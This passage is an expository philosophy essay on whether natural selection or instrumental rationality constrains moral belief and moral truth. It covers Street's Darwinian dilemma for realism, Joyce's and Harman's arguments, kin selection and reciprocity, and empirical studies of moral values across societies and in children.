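# Whether evolution or instrumental rationality constrains moral belief and moral truth

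## What it would mean for evolution or rationality to constrain morality

Nearly everyone believes that parents should care for their children. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) includes a similar belief, that we owe more help to our own children than to strangers, in a short list of judgements that recur across cultures and periods. Philosophers explain such beliefs in different ways. Perhaps people believe that parents should care for their children because they can see that it is true. Perhaps they believe it because ancestors who were inclined to look after their young left more descendants, whatever the moral truth might be. Or perhaps any rational agent must accept it, as philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant hold about moral requirements in general.

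The dispute belongs to metaethics, which studies what moral claims mean, whether any of them are true and how anyone could know. Few people in the field deny that human beings evolved by natural selection or that rational agents choose means that suit their ends. Either fact might constrain morality, but "constrain" can mean several things. Evolution might limit which moral beliefs people find credible. It might also affect whether people are entitled to those beliefs or even, on some views, what the moral truth is. Similarly, a rule of rationality might limit what an agent can consistently want without making any act right or wrong.

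The explanations of the belief about parents can also combine, as in the example of parental care in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*. Selection for looking after offspring may well have shaped how people feel about their children, but this may be only part of why they think they have special duties to them. They may also see good reasons for special care. Parents can use the same ability to weigh reasons to judge when to hold back, for instance when a benefit to their own child would be unjust to somebody else's.

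### Four questions about one belief

Four questions are easy to conflate here, and most of the confusion in the subject comes from assuming that an answer to one settles another.

- What causes people to believe that parents should care for their children?
- Are they justified in believing it?
- What, if anything, makes it true?
- Which final ends, meaning things an agent wants for their own sake, can an agent coherently have? Could a parent be perfectly consistent and want nothing for the child?

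The word "morality" has two senses, which can make it easy to confuse moral belief with moral truth. In one sense, it refers to things scientists can observe, such as people making moral judgements, feeling guilt and resenting cheats. In the other, it refers to how we ought to live. A biologist who studies how parental duty became a human norm uses the word in the first sense. A mother who wonders how much of her income should go to her children, and how much to strangers in greater need, is asking about morality in the second sense. An anthropologist could describe her society's moral code in full without answering her question.

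Suppose biologists showed that natural selection fully explains the belief about parents. The belief could still be true, since a true belief can have causes unrelated to its truth. Someone who dreams the date of a battle, for example, may dream the right one. Whether people would still be justified in holding the belief is harder to say, and Street's evolutionary argument against realism depends on the answer. It is a debunking argument, which holds that a belief loses its justification once we learn what caused it. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, says explicitly that such an argument, if it works, shows that we cannot know moral truths of a certain kind, not that there are none.

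Whether a truth depends on what people think is also a separate question from whether people can know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of a diamond. The fact that it is carbon does not depend on what anyone thinks. The fact that it is worth $1,000 does, yet a jeweller can know it perfectly well. Similarly, people might know many moral truths even if those truths depended on human attitudes, and they might be very bad at discovering moral truths that were entirely independent of those attitudes.

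People most often leave out the question about ends. Suppose a father wants nothing for his daughter and cares only about his stamp collection. His desires do not conflict, and he collects stamps efficiently. He may be coherent, but it does not follow that he does no wrong. A proof that no agent could coherently be so indifferent would establish something about what agents must want. Concluding that parents *should* care for their children would require a further premise linking moral truth to what agents must want.

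Some philosophers accept a premise like that, so the four questions are not entirely separate. Many arguments about evolution, rationality and morality use an answer to one of them to support an answer to another, and the premise linking the two answers deserves attention in each case.

### Realism and its kinds

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true independently of the attitudes anyone has towards them now or would have after reflection. These attitudes, which Street calls evaluative attitudes, include desires, approval and disapproval, judgements about reasons or value, and the unreflective sense that a situation calls for some response. Street defines realism more broadly, to cover all evaluative truths, including moral truths and truths about what is good for someone or what anyone has reason to do.

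Street uses the claim that Hitler was morally depraved to make the independence in question precise. Realists accept that the truth of this claim depends on Hitler's own attitudes, since it would have been false had he valued peace and universal human rights. But they hold that, given what he did value, the claim is true whatever stance anyone, including Hitler, takes towards it. On their view, he would have been depraved even if everyone alive came to admire him and continued to do so after long thought.

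Whether a mother has wronged her son may depend on what she intended and how much he suffered. Realism allows this because those facts about their minds are part of what we are judging, but it rules out dependence on the attitudes of whoever is doing the judging.

The words "after reflection" also matter. Suppose the mother thinks she has no reason to visit her son in hospital. An antirealist can say she is mistaken because her other values, if she thought them through, would lead her to judge differently. A realist allows that she might be mistaken even if no amount of reflection from her starting point would change her mind. Many writers call this feature of moral truths stance-independence, a term Street takes from the philosopher Russ Shafer-Landau.

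Realists disagree about what sort of facts these are. Naturalist realists hold that moral facts are natural facts, with causes and effects like any others, so Hitler's depravity can help explain what he did. Street compares the identity of moral and natural facts to that of water and H2O, which nobody could have discovered by thinking about the word "water". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) uses as its stock example the theory that goodness is pleasure, though many naturalists hold more complicated views. "Natural" has no settled definition, but natural facts are usually defined as those that scientific methods can reveal.

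Non-naturalist realists hold that moral facts are irreducibly normative. On this view, moral facts are about what ought to be or what counts in favour of what, cannot be captured in scientific terms, and cause nothing. For example, a parent might get up at night to feed a child because the child is crying or because the parent believes that parents should feed their children, but the fact that they should would not be a cause.

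### The anti-realist alternatives

Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of attitudes. They do so in three main ways.

Constructivists hold that moral truths exist and depend on what agents would accept under specified conditions of reasoning or choice. On one such view, a parent has a reason to care for a child if the parent would judge so after reflecting until all their judgements fit together stably.

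Expressivists hold that someone who says "parents should care for their children" expresses an attitude, such as approval or a plan, and does not describe a fact. In an early version of this view, the philosopher A. J. Ayer argued in 1936 that saying "stealing money is wrong" amounts to saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval.

Error theorists hold that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts but always fail, because there are no moral facts. They view moral talk roughly as an atheist views talk about God.

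Philosophers disagree about whether constructivism is a form of realism, partly because they use the labels differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines the core of realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. A constructivist can accept that core, though some accounts of realism also require moral facts to be independent of human thought. John Rawls, who brought the term "constructivism" into moral theory in 1980, presented the view as an alternative to both realism and anti-realism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) lists some philosophers who classify it as realist and others, including Street, who classify it as anti-realist. The narrower definition of realism, which requires independence, is the useful one for questions about evolution because evolutionary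 arguments typically target attitude-independent truths.

Anti-realism is also distinct from relativism, the view that moral claims are true only relative to some person or group. Someone who thought that different social castes have different duties, and that this is a fact about the universe whatever anybody feels about it, would be both a relativist and a realist.

### Tracking and correlation

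If parents should care for their children and nearly everyone believes this, then belief and truth match. When many beliefs match the truth, philosophers call this correlation, whatever the reason for the match. Tracking is stronger than correlation, because beliefs *track* truths only when people hold those beliefs because of those truths.

Street sets out two evolutionary stories that differ on whether the truth of a moral judgement helps explain why we make it. In both, judging that one has special duties to one's children helped our ancestors to reproduce. In the first, the tracking story, the judgement helped because it was true, and creatures who could grasp such truths did better than those who could not. In the second, the judgement helped because it got parents to feed and protect their young, and it would have had that effect whether or not it was true. Both stories are consistent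 with the belief being widespread and having been useful, so those facts alone don't show which story is correct.

Moral beliefs that correlate with moral truths without tracking them need not do so by luck. A falling barometer correlates with a coming storm because low air pressure causes both, and some realists think a third factor similarly connects moral belief and moral truth. Naturalists can read "because of those truths" causally, but non-naturalists, who hold that moral facts cause nothing, must either give "because" another sense or claim only a correlation.

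### Ends, means and reasons

A final end is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental end is something the agent wants for what it leads to. Suppose a father works night shifts to earn money for medicine so that his daughter will recover. Her recovery is a final end if he wants it for its own sake. If he wants it only so that she can support him in old age, it is an instrumental end, like the money, and he might act the same way in either case.

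A father's concern for his daughter can be final, meaning that he wants her well-being for its own sake, even if natural selection explains why fathers have such concern. An evolutionary explanation may cite how many descendants caring parents left, but the father need not want descendants at all.

Instrumental rationality consists in taking the means one believes necessary or best for one's ends. In *Structural Rationality*, Kiesewetter and Worsnip give the example of someone who fails to do this. The person intends to shop for groceries today and believes that this requires getting on the bike now, but does not intend to get on the bike. Each attitude might be fine by itself, but they clash in combination, and an observer can see this without any view on whether the shopping is worth doing. Rules about how attitudes must fit together, such as the one this person breaks and the rule against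 believing something and also believing its opposite, are called coherence requirements.

People often mean more than coherence by "rational". It seems irrational to bet one's life savings on a horse race, even though the gambler's attitudes may be coherent. The fault, if there is one, is that the gambler is not responding to strong reasons against the bet. Kiesewetter and Worsnip call this second standard substantive rationality. Its defenders usually limit it to reasons that the agent's evidence makes available, so a diner who eats fish with no sign that it carries salmonella is unlucky rather than irrational. Other philosophers agree that responding to reasons matters but would reserve the word "rationality" for coherence alone.

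An agent's intentions can be coherent even when, on some views, he ought not to act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants more than anything to start a nuclear war. He knows that forming the intention to press a certain button will bring one about, and he forms it. His intention is coherent with his desire and beliefs, but whether he has reason to press the button depends on where reasons come from. If they come from an agent's strongest desires, he ought to press it. If they come from what is valuable independently of those desires, presumably he ought not. The instrumental principle leaves open whether reason can criticise ends, as Wallace and Kiesewetter note in *Practical Reason* (2024), but on the Humean view, named after David Hume, reason guides the choice of means and does not dictate final ends.

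The claim that rational agency tracks moral truth can therefore mean two things. If rationality is coherence, including the efficient choice of means, the claim is bold, because it implies that an agent who merely keeps its beliefs and ends in order will thereby form moral beliefs that are explained by the moral truth. If rationality is responsiveness to reasons, the claim is close to a definition, at least for anyone who thinks that moral truths give every agent reasons, since an agent who responds to all available reasons will respond to the moral ones. That reading leaves open whether moral truths do give every agent reasons, and whether any actual agent responds to all the reasons available to it. The stamp collector who ignores his daughter may be fully rational in the first sense, but he is not rational in the second if he has reasons to care for her and can see the facts that give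 him those reasons.

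## What natural selection explains about moral belief

Biologists have good explanations of why helping others survives natural selection, even though animals that share food have less for themselves and their young, and so should leave fewer descendants than animals that take without sharing. But these are explanations of behaviour. Anyone who argues from evolution to a conclusion about morality must also connect helpful behaviour to the belief that people *ought* to help, and philosophers have examined that step less closely than the rest of the argument.

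### How helping can spread

A gene that leads its carrier to help relatives can spread because relatives often carry copies of the same gene. Biologists call this kin selection. The biologist William Hamilton stated the condition for it in the 1960s: selection favours helping when

*rB* > *C*

Here *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in expected offspring. Their relatedness, *r*, is roughly the chance that they share a given gene through recent common descent. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

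Suppose a woman can give away food in a hard winter. The gift would lower her own expected number of surviving children by one and raise the recipient's by three. If the recipient is her sister, *rB* is 1/2 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours the gift. If the recipient is her cousin, *rB* is 1/8 × 3 = 0.375, so selection works against it. The cousin would have to gain more than eight children to reverse the result. People do not need to calculate this to behave roughly as the rule describes, provided they grow more attached to those they were raised with.

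Hamilton's rule also predicts conflict within families, as the biologist Robert Trivers pointed out in 1974. A mother is equally related to her infant and to the next child she might bear, so selection favours weaning once further nursing would harm the next child more than it helps this one. But the infant is related to itself by 1 and to a full sibling by only 1/2, so selection favours infants who keep demanding milk until the harm to the sibling is twice the benefit to themselves.

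Unrelated animals can also benefit from helping each other if they meet repeatedly. Trivers called this reciprocal altruism. Suppose two foragers meet on five days, and each day both decide whether to share. Sharing takes 1 unit from the giver and gives the other forager 3. A forager who plays "tit-for-tat" shares on the first day and then copies what the other did last time. Two tit-for-tat players each gain 2 units a day, or 10 over the five days, while two cheats who never share gain nothing. If a cheat meets a tit-for-tat player, the cheat gains 3 on the first day and nothing afterwards, and the tit-for-tat player loses 1.

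The cheat does better than the reciprocator in any single pairing, but reciprocators do better overall once they are common enough to meet one another. In this example, if foragers pair up at random, reciprocators do better when they make up more than an eighth of the population. The result also depends on nobody knowing which meeting will be the last, since a forager who knew would gain by cheating in it.

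Neither explanation concerns motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes biological altruism, which concerns who gains and loses offspring, from psychological altruism, which is caring about others for their own sake. Moral judgement is distinct from both, since a man may love his brother and help him without thinking that brothers ought to help each other.

### Selection on what people value

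Street bridges this gap with what she calls basic evaluative tendencies. These are unreflective, wordless inclinations to experience something as called for, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks. Some of these tendencies help a creature to reproduce, while others, such as an inclination to do things because they endanger its life, would soon kill it. Street therefore expects selection to have acted on these tendencies relentlessly.

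As evidence, she compares judgements that people widely accept with reversed versions that they could have accepted instead.

| Widely accepted | Reversed |
|---|---|
| That an act would help a family member is a reason to do it. | That an act would help a family member is a reason not to do it. |
| If someone has treated you well, you have reason to treat them well in return. | If someone has treated you well, you have reason to harm them in return. |
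| Altruistic people deserve admiration and reward. | Altruistic people deserve dislike and punishment. |

Street explains the first accepted judgement by kin selection and the other two by reciprocal altruism. She says that if the reversed judgements had prevailed across cultures, that would have been powerful evidence against her hypothesis. She also points to chimpanzees, who seem to experience being groomed or given food by another as counting in favour of helping that individual later.

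Street does not think people inherit moral beliefs. Whether someone accepts that one ought to return favours probably depends far more on upbringing and culture than on genes. She thinks the basic tendencies were heritable for most of our history and existed long before language, and that full judgements came later and built on them. People can also notice a tendency in themselves and reject it. So she claims only that if the basic tendencies had been very different, our considered judgements would have differed too, in loosely corresponding ways. Male lions, for example, often kill cubs that are not their own, and the mothers then mate with them. Street thinks that if humans had evolved with similar inclinations, our considered views about killing children would probably be different.

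### Selection for moral judgement itself

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), the philosopher Richard Joyce proposes instead that selection produced the capacity to make moral judgements at all, whatever their content. Cooperation usually benefits people in the long run, but they may be tempted to cheat for an immediate gain. A fisherman who stands to gain from his partner's trust for years may still want to keep the whole of today's catch. Sharing would serve his interests better, but people judge their long-term interests badly when they are hungry. He might also want to help his partner but want the fish more. If he believes that he *must* share, and would feel guilty if he did not, he is more likely to share.

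According to Singer's (2006) review of *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce explains how feelings become moral judgements by borrowing Hume's idea that the mind projects its own sentiments onto the world. Joyce suggests that selection favoured people who projected their sentiments in this way and so experienced moral demands as coming from outside themselves, with an authority they could not dismiss. On this view, moral concepts may be innate even if no particular moral belief is, and culture supplies much of the content.

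Singer retells a story from the primatologist Frans de Waal that illustrates how Joyce's hypothesis differs from Street's. A chimpanzee called Puist helped another, Luit, to fend off an attacker. When the attacker later turned on Puist, she beckoned to Luit for support, but he did nothing. After the fight, she furiously attacked Luit. Street could count Puist's anger as an early form of the judgement that favours deserve to be returned. On Joyce's view it is not a moral judgement, because he thinks making one requires language in which to commit oneself to a standard. Singer suspects that Joyce demands too much of chimpanzees.

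Either hypothesis could be true without the other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Moral judgement might be a by-product of general intelligence, while inherited feelings still shape what people judge. Or selection might have produced the capacity for moral judgement, while people work out its content for themselves, much as they do in physics. Street and Joyce therefore need different evidence. Street needs evidence of widespread patterns in what people value, and Joyce needs signs that moral judgement is a distinct kind of thinking that develops early and everywhere.

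### What sixty societies praise

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse present the largest body of evidence about the content of moral beliefs in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They used game theory to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting others' possessions. They predicted that people everywhere would regard all seven as morally good.

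To test this, they searched an archive of ethnographies covering 60 societies, chosen from six regions to be as representative as possible. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources. Two of the researchers coded each paragraph for whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as good or bad, and a third coder, who did not know the hypothesis, checked the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. This gave 962 observations, and in 961 of them the behaviour counted as good. The exception was an ethnographer's report that the Chuuk of Micronesia admired people who stole openly, because open theft showed that the thief feared no one. In seven other passages about the Chuuk, respect for property counted as good.

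This is strong evidence that societies do not generally hold Street's reversed judgements. It is weaker evidence that every society holds all seven values, since the records for an average society mentioned only 4.4 of them. The coders' initial agreement was moderate, at 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For dividing disputed resources it was only 0.14, because the third coder had counted ordinary sharing. The coders settled these differences by discussion, and they never disagreed about whether a passage presented a behaviour as good or bad, so better coding would be unlikely to overturn the main result.

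The coding was also coarse. A mere mention of "family loyalty" counted as approval of helping kin, even though it did not specify who belongs to the family or what loyalty requires. We cannot infer from the pattern that genes produced it. Curry and colleagues describe morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation, and neighbours who need to cooperate could develop similar rules in either way.

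### Infants and schoolchildren

Studies of infants might help to separate the two routes, since infants have had little time to learn from their culture. In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants of six and ten months a wooden character with eyes trying to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants were then allowed to reach for either of these two, 14 of the 16 older infants and all 12 of the younger ones reached for the helper.

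A much larger replication, ManyBabies 4, did not find this preference. Its 37 laboratories on five continents analysed the choices of 567 infants between about five and a half and ten and a half months old. Of those who saw the climber, 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. *Correction to "Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers"* (2025) amended the report of one analysis but changed no conclusions. Infants may still prefer helpers in other set-ups or at later ages, but the hill experiment no longer gives good reason to think that they evaluate others before anyone teaches them to. Even a reliable preference would fall well short of what Joyce means by moral judgement.

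Joyce relies more on work by the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel. Turiel and his students found that American children of about three already distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. The children say that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, and wrong in other schools too. They consider a rule about what to wear less serious, and think the teacher can change it. If all children make this distinction early, they may be born predisposed to make it.

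Kelly, Stich and colleagues (2007), in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction*, objected that nearly all the evidence involved playground harms. They tested a wider range of cases online. In one, a ship's officer whips a sailor for being drunk on duty. Participants were much readier to accept the whipping if it took place 300 years ago, when it was normal practice, than on a modern ship. In other cases, their verdict on a harmful act depended on whether someone in authority had permitted the act. On Turiel's account, judgements about harm should not vary in this way.

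*Attacking The Moral/Conventional Distinction* replies that the victims in several of these cases, unlike those in the playground, have done something wrong themselves. People may think that authorities can decide how to punish offenders but that nobody can authorise harming the innocent. This is a fair point about the sailor, and it may save a narrower version of Turiel's distinction.

Other findings count against the claim that the distinction is universal. The anthropologist Richard Shweder found that Indians often treated rules about food, clothing and sex as moral where Americans treated them as conventional. Even if the distinction were universal and appeared early, it would not have to be innate. Turiel belongs to a tradition that psychologists call constructivist, which is unrelated to constructivism in metaethics. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Moral Development* describes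 this tradition as holding that moral views are neither preprogrammed from birth nor copied from parents. A child who sees that hitting makes others cry, and that wearing the wrong clothes does not, has some evidence for working out the difference.

### The case against both hypotheses

Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the causal premise that natural selection explains people's moral beliefs. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* argues that neither Joyce nor Street has given good support for this premise.

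The first objection to Joyce is that his explanation covers too much. Someone who needs to store food before winter is also tempted by present comfort, and the thought that she ought to get on with it would help her just as a moral thought helps the fisherman. If selection produced moral judgement to overcome temptation, it should have produced judgements about prudence, and perhaps about evidence, for the same reason. Joyce does not want his scepticism to spread that far, because his own argument relies on judgements about what the evidence supports.

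Brain imaging does not point to a special moral faculty either. In a 2011 study by Carolyn Parkinson and colleagues, participants judged stories involving harm, dishonesty or disgust. The study found no brain area that was active in all judgements of moral wrongness and only in those judgements. Such an area would have supported Joyce, but its absence is weak evidence against him because, as the critique concedes, selection often puts existing mechanisms to new uses.

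Street faces the charge of choosing convenient examples. Many people believe that racism is deplorable or that we should protect future generations, and it is hard to see how either belief would have helped our ancestors reproduce. Beliefs that plausibly would have helped, such as that contraception is wrong or that a man may kill his stepchildren, are far from universal. Street can answer that culture and reflection have pulled people away from their basic tendencies. But if she counts every belief that fits with reproductive advantage as support for her hypothesis and attributes every exception to culture, she needs independent evidence that these tendencies exist.

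*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* finds little evidence that natural selection explains moral beliefs. Hamilton's rule and tit-for-tat explain animals' behaviour rather than their beliefs. Most models of reciprocity also involve just two individuals who differ only in strategy, whereas moral rules often concern whole groups with leaders and dependants. And if a mother already feels driven to feed her child, it is unclear what evolutionary advantage she would gain from also believing that she should.

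Attitudes to slavery and the position of women have changed within a few generations, too fast for genetic change to explain. Almost every society restricts harm, but some allow people to harm only outsiders, while others permit harm to women or disabled people within the group. A rule as minimal as "do not harm others indiscriminately" may be a sensible solution that intelligent creatures keep finding, like covering one's head in the sun.

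These objections weaken some parts of Street's account more than others. The rapid change in attitudes to slavery shows that genes do not fix those attitudes, but Street never claimed that they did. The comparison with covering one's head fits parental care poorly, because other mammals look after their young without working out that it is a good idea. Street's hypothesis is most plausible for attachment to children and kin, and much less plausible for the whole range of things people value.

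### How much the details matter

Some philosophers think this dispute is irrelevant. Guy Kahane writes that it does not matter whether any particular evolutionary explanation is true, as long as some such explanation is likely to be. Vavova also regards the specific empirical claim as replaceable, and Street asks only for an account very roughly like hers. Their arguments need an explanation that would work equally well whether moral beliefs were true or false.

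The reply has some force, but it weakens the argument. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* points out that much of the argument's appeal comes from the apparent backing of biology. Sceptics have always been able to say that our moral beliefs *might* have causes unconnected with their truth. An argument from evolution seemed to show that they probably do, but it can show this only with a reasonably well-supported account of those causes. If the argument is purely conditional, it leaves open whether anyone has reason to doubt their moral beliefs.

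Cultural evolution is the obvious alternative to genetic evolution as an explanation. Beliefs and customs vary, some spread more than others, and children acquire them from parents, peers and people they admire. This process is much faster than genetic evolution and can differ between societies, so it fits both the changes in attitudes to slavery and the variety of rules about harm. But it is less clearly indifferent to truth. People who learn from each other can notice inconsistencies and demand evidence, and social learning has led to knowledge in science and mathematics. The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that people who are good at finding out the truth tend to gain influence and so spread what they have learned. But influential people, such as slaveholders, have also spread beliefs that suited them, so we can't tell whether cultural evolution supports or undermines a particular moral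 belief without examining how that belief spread.

Inherited tendencies and culture may also work together. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell think that humans evolved to develop different moral responses in different conditions. They reject the common view that evolution left humans with a fixed, tribal morality that extends little concern to strangers. Some water fleas grow protective helmets only when the water carries chemical traces of predators. On Buchanan and Powell's account, hostility to outsiders similarly develops where people meet signs of danger from other groups, such as violence, infectious disease or competition for scarce food. In safer and richer societies with good institutions, people can come to include strangers, and even animals, in their moral concern.

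If the same evolutionary inheritance helps to explain both the villager who thinks that outsiders count for nothing and the campaigner who thinks that everyone counts equally, natural selection alone does not explain why either holds one belief rather than the other. The explanation would also have to include how safe they were, what their institutions were like and, if moral reasoning has any influence of its own, the arguments they had heard.

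## The Darwinian dilemma for moral realism

If natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, realists need to say how that influence is related to the attitude-independent truths they believe in. Street argues that they have two possible answers and that both are unacceptable. In numbered steps, her argument runs:

1. Natural selection has had an enormous, though indirect, influence on people's evaluative judgements.
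2. Realists must say either that this influence has no relation to the independent evaluative truths or that it has some relation to them.
3. If it has none, then most of our evaluative judgements are probably false, barring an incredible coincidence.
4. It is implausible that most of them are false, and equally implausible that such a coincidence occurred.
5. If there is a relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths.
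6. That is a poor scientific explanation, because a better one makes no mention of evaluative truths.
7. So realism has no acceptable account of the relation, and we should reject it.

### If selection had nothing to do with moral truth

Street compares the first answer to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck, since the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go. Similarly, selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever judgements helped them leave descendants. If it is an independent truth that parents should care for their children, this answer implies that we believe it only by luck.

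Street does not think that reasoning could have corrected for evolution's influence on our values, because people can only test their values against other values with the same history. She concludes that a realist who denies any relation between this influence and evaluative truth must accept a far-fetched scepticism. She considers it more plausible that the two are related, since the overlap between the judgements we take to be true and those selection would have favoured seems too great to be chance.

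### If selection favoured grasping moral truth

The obvious explanation for the overlap is the tracking account, which holds that creatures who could recognise evaluative truths did better than those who could not. Derek Parfit suggested to Street that selection may have favoured humans for their ability to respond to reasons, just as it favoured cheetahs for their speed. This account is awkward for non-naturalists, who hold that moral facts cause nothing, because it makes those facts part of the causal history of our species.

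On Street's alternative, the adaptive link account, evaluative judgements link circumstances to responses that help the organism. The reflex that pulls a hand back from a hot surface does this too, as does the mechanism that snaps a Venus flytrap shut on an insect, but Street thinks evaluative judgements do it more flexibly. A forager who feels that a gift of food calls for a return is more likely to give something back, and so to receive food again. She needs true beliefs about who gave her the food, but the feeling that she should repay them helps her by leading her to do so, whether or not it is true that she should.

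Street treats the two accounts as rival scientific hypotheses and compares them in three respects, one of which is parsimony. On both accounts, certain judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce, but only the tracking account uses independent moral truths to explain why. This alone should not trouble someone who already believes in such truths on other grounds, since they are then not an extra assumption. But it means that the evolutionary history gives nobody a new reason to believe in them.

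The tracking account is also less clear. Street points out that knowing a truth does not always benefit a creature. An animal that notices a fire or a predator is more likely to survive, but most animals would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and the ability to do so would use energy. Realists therefore need to explain how grasping moral truths helped. Non-natural moral facts cannot physically harm anyone, as fires and predators can. Naturalists can appeal to facts that have physical effects, but they must still identify which natural fact makes it true that parents should care for their children, and explain why noticing that fact led to more descendants. The adaptive link account gives a simpler explanation: ancestors who judged that they should care for their children tended to do it, and so left more descendants.

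The remaining comparison concerns how much each account explains, and Street uses several kinds of judgement to test it.

| Judgement | Tracking account | Adaptive link account |
|---|---|---|
| Parents have special duties to their children (very widely held). | It is true, and grasping it helped. | People who judged this way raised more children. |
| Outsiders deserve worse treatment than members of one's own group (a deep human tendency). | No explanation, if the judgement is false. | It directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. |
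| That something is purple is a reason to scream at it (nobody thinks so). | It is false. | Screaming at purple things would have been useless or harmful. |

The tracking account also leaves a coincidence unexplained in the case of parents. The truths our ancestors supposedly grasped are exactly what we would expect them to believe if selection had favoured useful judgements regardless of their truth.

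The bias against outsiders is harder for realists to explain. They could reply that a generally reliable capacity sometimes goes wrong, as eyesight does in poor light. But they must still explain why selection favoured this particular error, and the natural explanation is that it was useful. Once they accept that explanation for one deep tendency, they need a reason not to accept it for parental care. Some might say that people now reject the bias because they have recognised the moral truth. Street replies that people can also reject a tendency because it conflicts with other things they value, so the adaptive link account is compatible with people rejecting the bias.

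The adaptive link account is clearly the better explanation of these cases, but it is weaker at explaining beliefs that brought no obvious reproductive benefit.

Step 5 is less secure than the comparison that follows it. Street says that a realist who asserts any relation between selection and moral truth must accept the tracking account. But selection might have favoured judgements that match moral truths without favouring them *because* they are true, as realists who propose third-factor accounts maintain. Anti-realists can explain the overlap differently, by saying that evolution shaped our attitudes and that moral truth depends on those attitudes.

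### Harman's burning cat

The suspicion that moral facts explain nothing is older than Street's argument. The philosopher Gilbert Harman compares two observers in *Ethics and observation*, a chapter of his 1977 book *The Nature of Morality*. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the paths of particles visible, and immediately thinks that a proton has gone by. Someone else turns a corner, sees children setting a cat on fire and immediately thinks that this is wrong.

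We can reasonably explain the physicist's thought by supposing that a proton really did pass through the chamber. If the physicist's training and expectations explained the thought equally well by themselves, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. To explain the other observer's thought, we need to suppose that children really were burning a cat and that the observer has certain moral views, but we do not seem to need to suppose that burning the cat really is wrong.

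Harman accepts that people can, in a sense, see that an act is wrong, and that a principle against causing needless suffering may explain why it is wrong. But the principle does not seem to explain why anybody thinks the act is wrong. Even if children burn a cat precisely because it is wrong, Harman replies, their belief that it is wrong is what explains their behaviour.

Harman does not think the argument threatens mathematics, even though numbers do not cause observations either. Physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so, he argues, their observations indirectly support it. They never seem to need a moral principle for this purpose.

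Harman therefore takes nihilism, the view that there are no moral facts, seriously, but he does not think it follows automatically. Facts about the average American citizen never explain what we observe about a particular American, yet we can have evidence about the average citizen. Moral facts might likewise consist of other facts that do explain things. Schechter's example, in *Explanatory Challenges in Metaethics*, is the view that being right just *is* maximising the satisfaction of preferences. Preferences explain a great deal, so on this view rightness needs no explanatory role of its own.

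Other naturalists look for explanations in which moral facts already appear. Nicholas Sturgeon suggests that Hitler's depravity helps explain why he started a world war, and that widespread opposition to slavery arose when it did partly because slavery had become especially bad. Non-naturalists cannot accept these explanations at face value. Schechter answers on their behalf that Hitler started the war because of his racism, paranoia and megalomania, rather than his depravity. A naturalist can reply that depravity consists in traits like these, so anyone who cites the traits is already citing the depravity.

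Street thinks her dilemma arises again for this reply. To work out which natural facts depravity consists in, naturalists have to rely on moral judgements, including the judgement that Hitler was depraved. If selection has influenced those judgements, naturalists must explain why those judgements are a good guide to which natural facts are identical to moral facts. Street finds it even harder to believe that selection favoured our ancestors for grasping truths as esoteric as these.

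Street exempts naturalists who think that different attitudes would have made different natural facts the moral ones, because she does not count them as realists. Naturalists who think that our attitudes don't determine which natural facts are the moral ones still face her question, even if they can answer Harman's. In *Justification and Explanation in Mathematics and Morality*, Clarke-Doane distinguishes two challenges that philosophers have often confused, justifying our moral beliefs and explaining why they are reliable. Schechter reads Harman as posing the first challenge and the best version of Street's argument as posing the second.

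### Joyce's superfluous moral facts

In *The Evolution of Morality*, Joyce combines Harman's point with a history of moral belief. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the argument, evolution explains why people have concepts such as fairness and guilt, while ordinary psychology and sociology explain the beliefs they form with them. Together these explanations give a complete history of moral belief without referring to any moral truth. Joyce thinks moral facts are superfluous in the same way as witches, because we can explain why people believed in witches without supposing that there were any.

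Sinclair, in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*, quotes Joyce's best-known illustration of why an evolutionary origin should affect our confidence in our moral beliefs. In it, you believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo, then discover that somebody once slipped you a pill that makes people believe this, and that another pill produces the opposite belief. Your belief is true, and the discovery does not show otherwise, but Joyce says that you should now regard it as dubious. He thinks that evolution supplied moral concepts rather than particular moral beliefs, so he also imagines a pill that makes people form beliefs about Napoleon in general, with random features of their surroundings triggering one belief or another.

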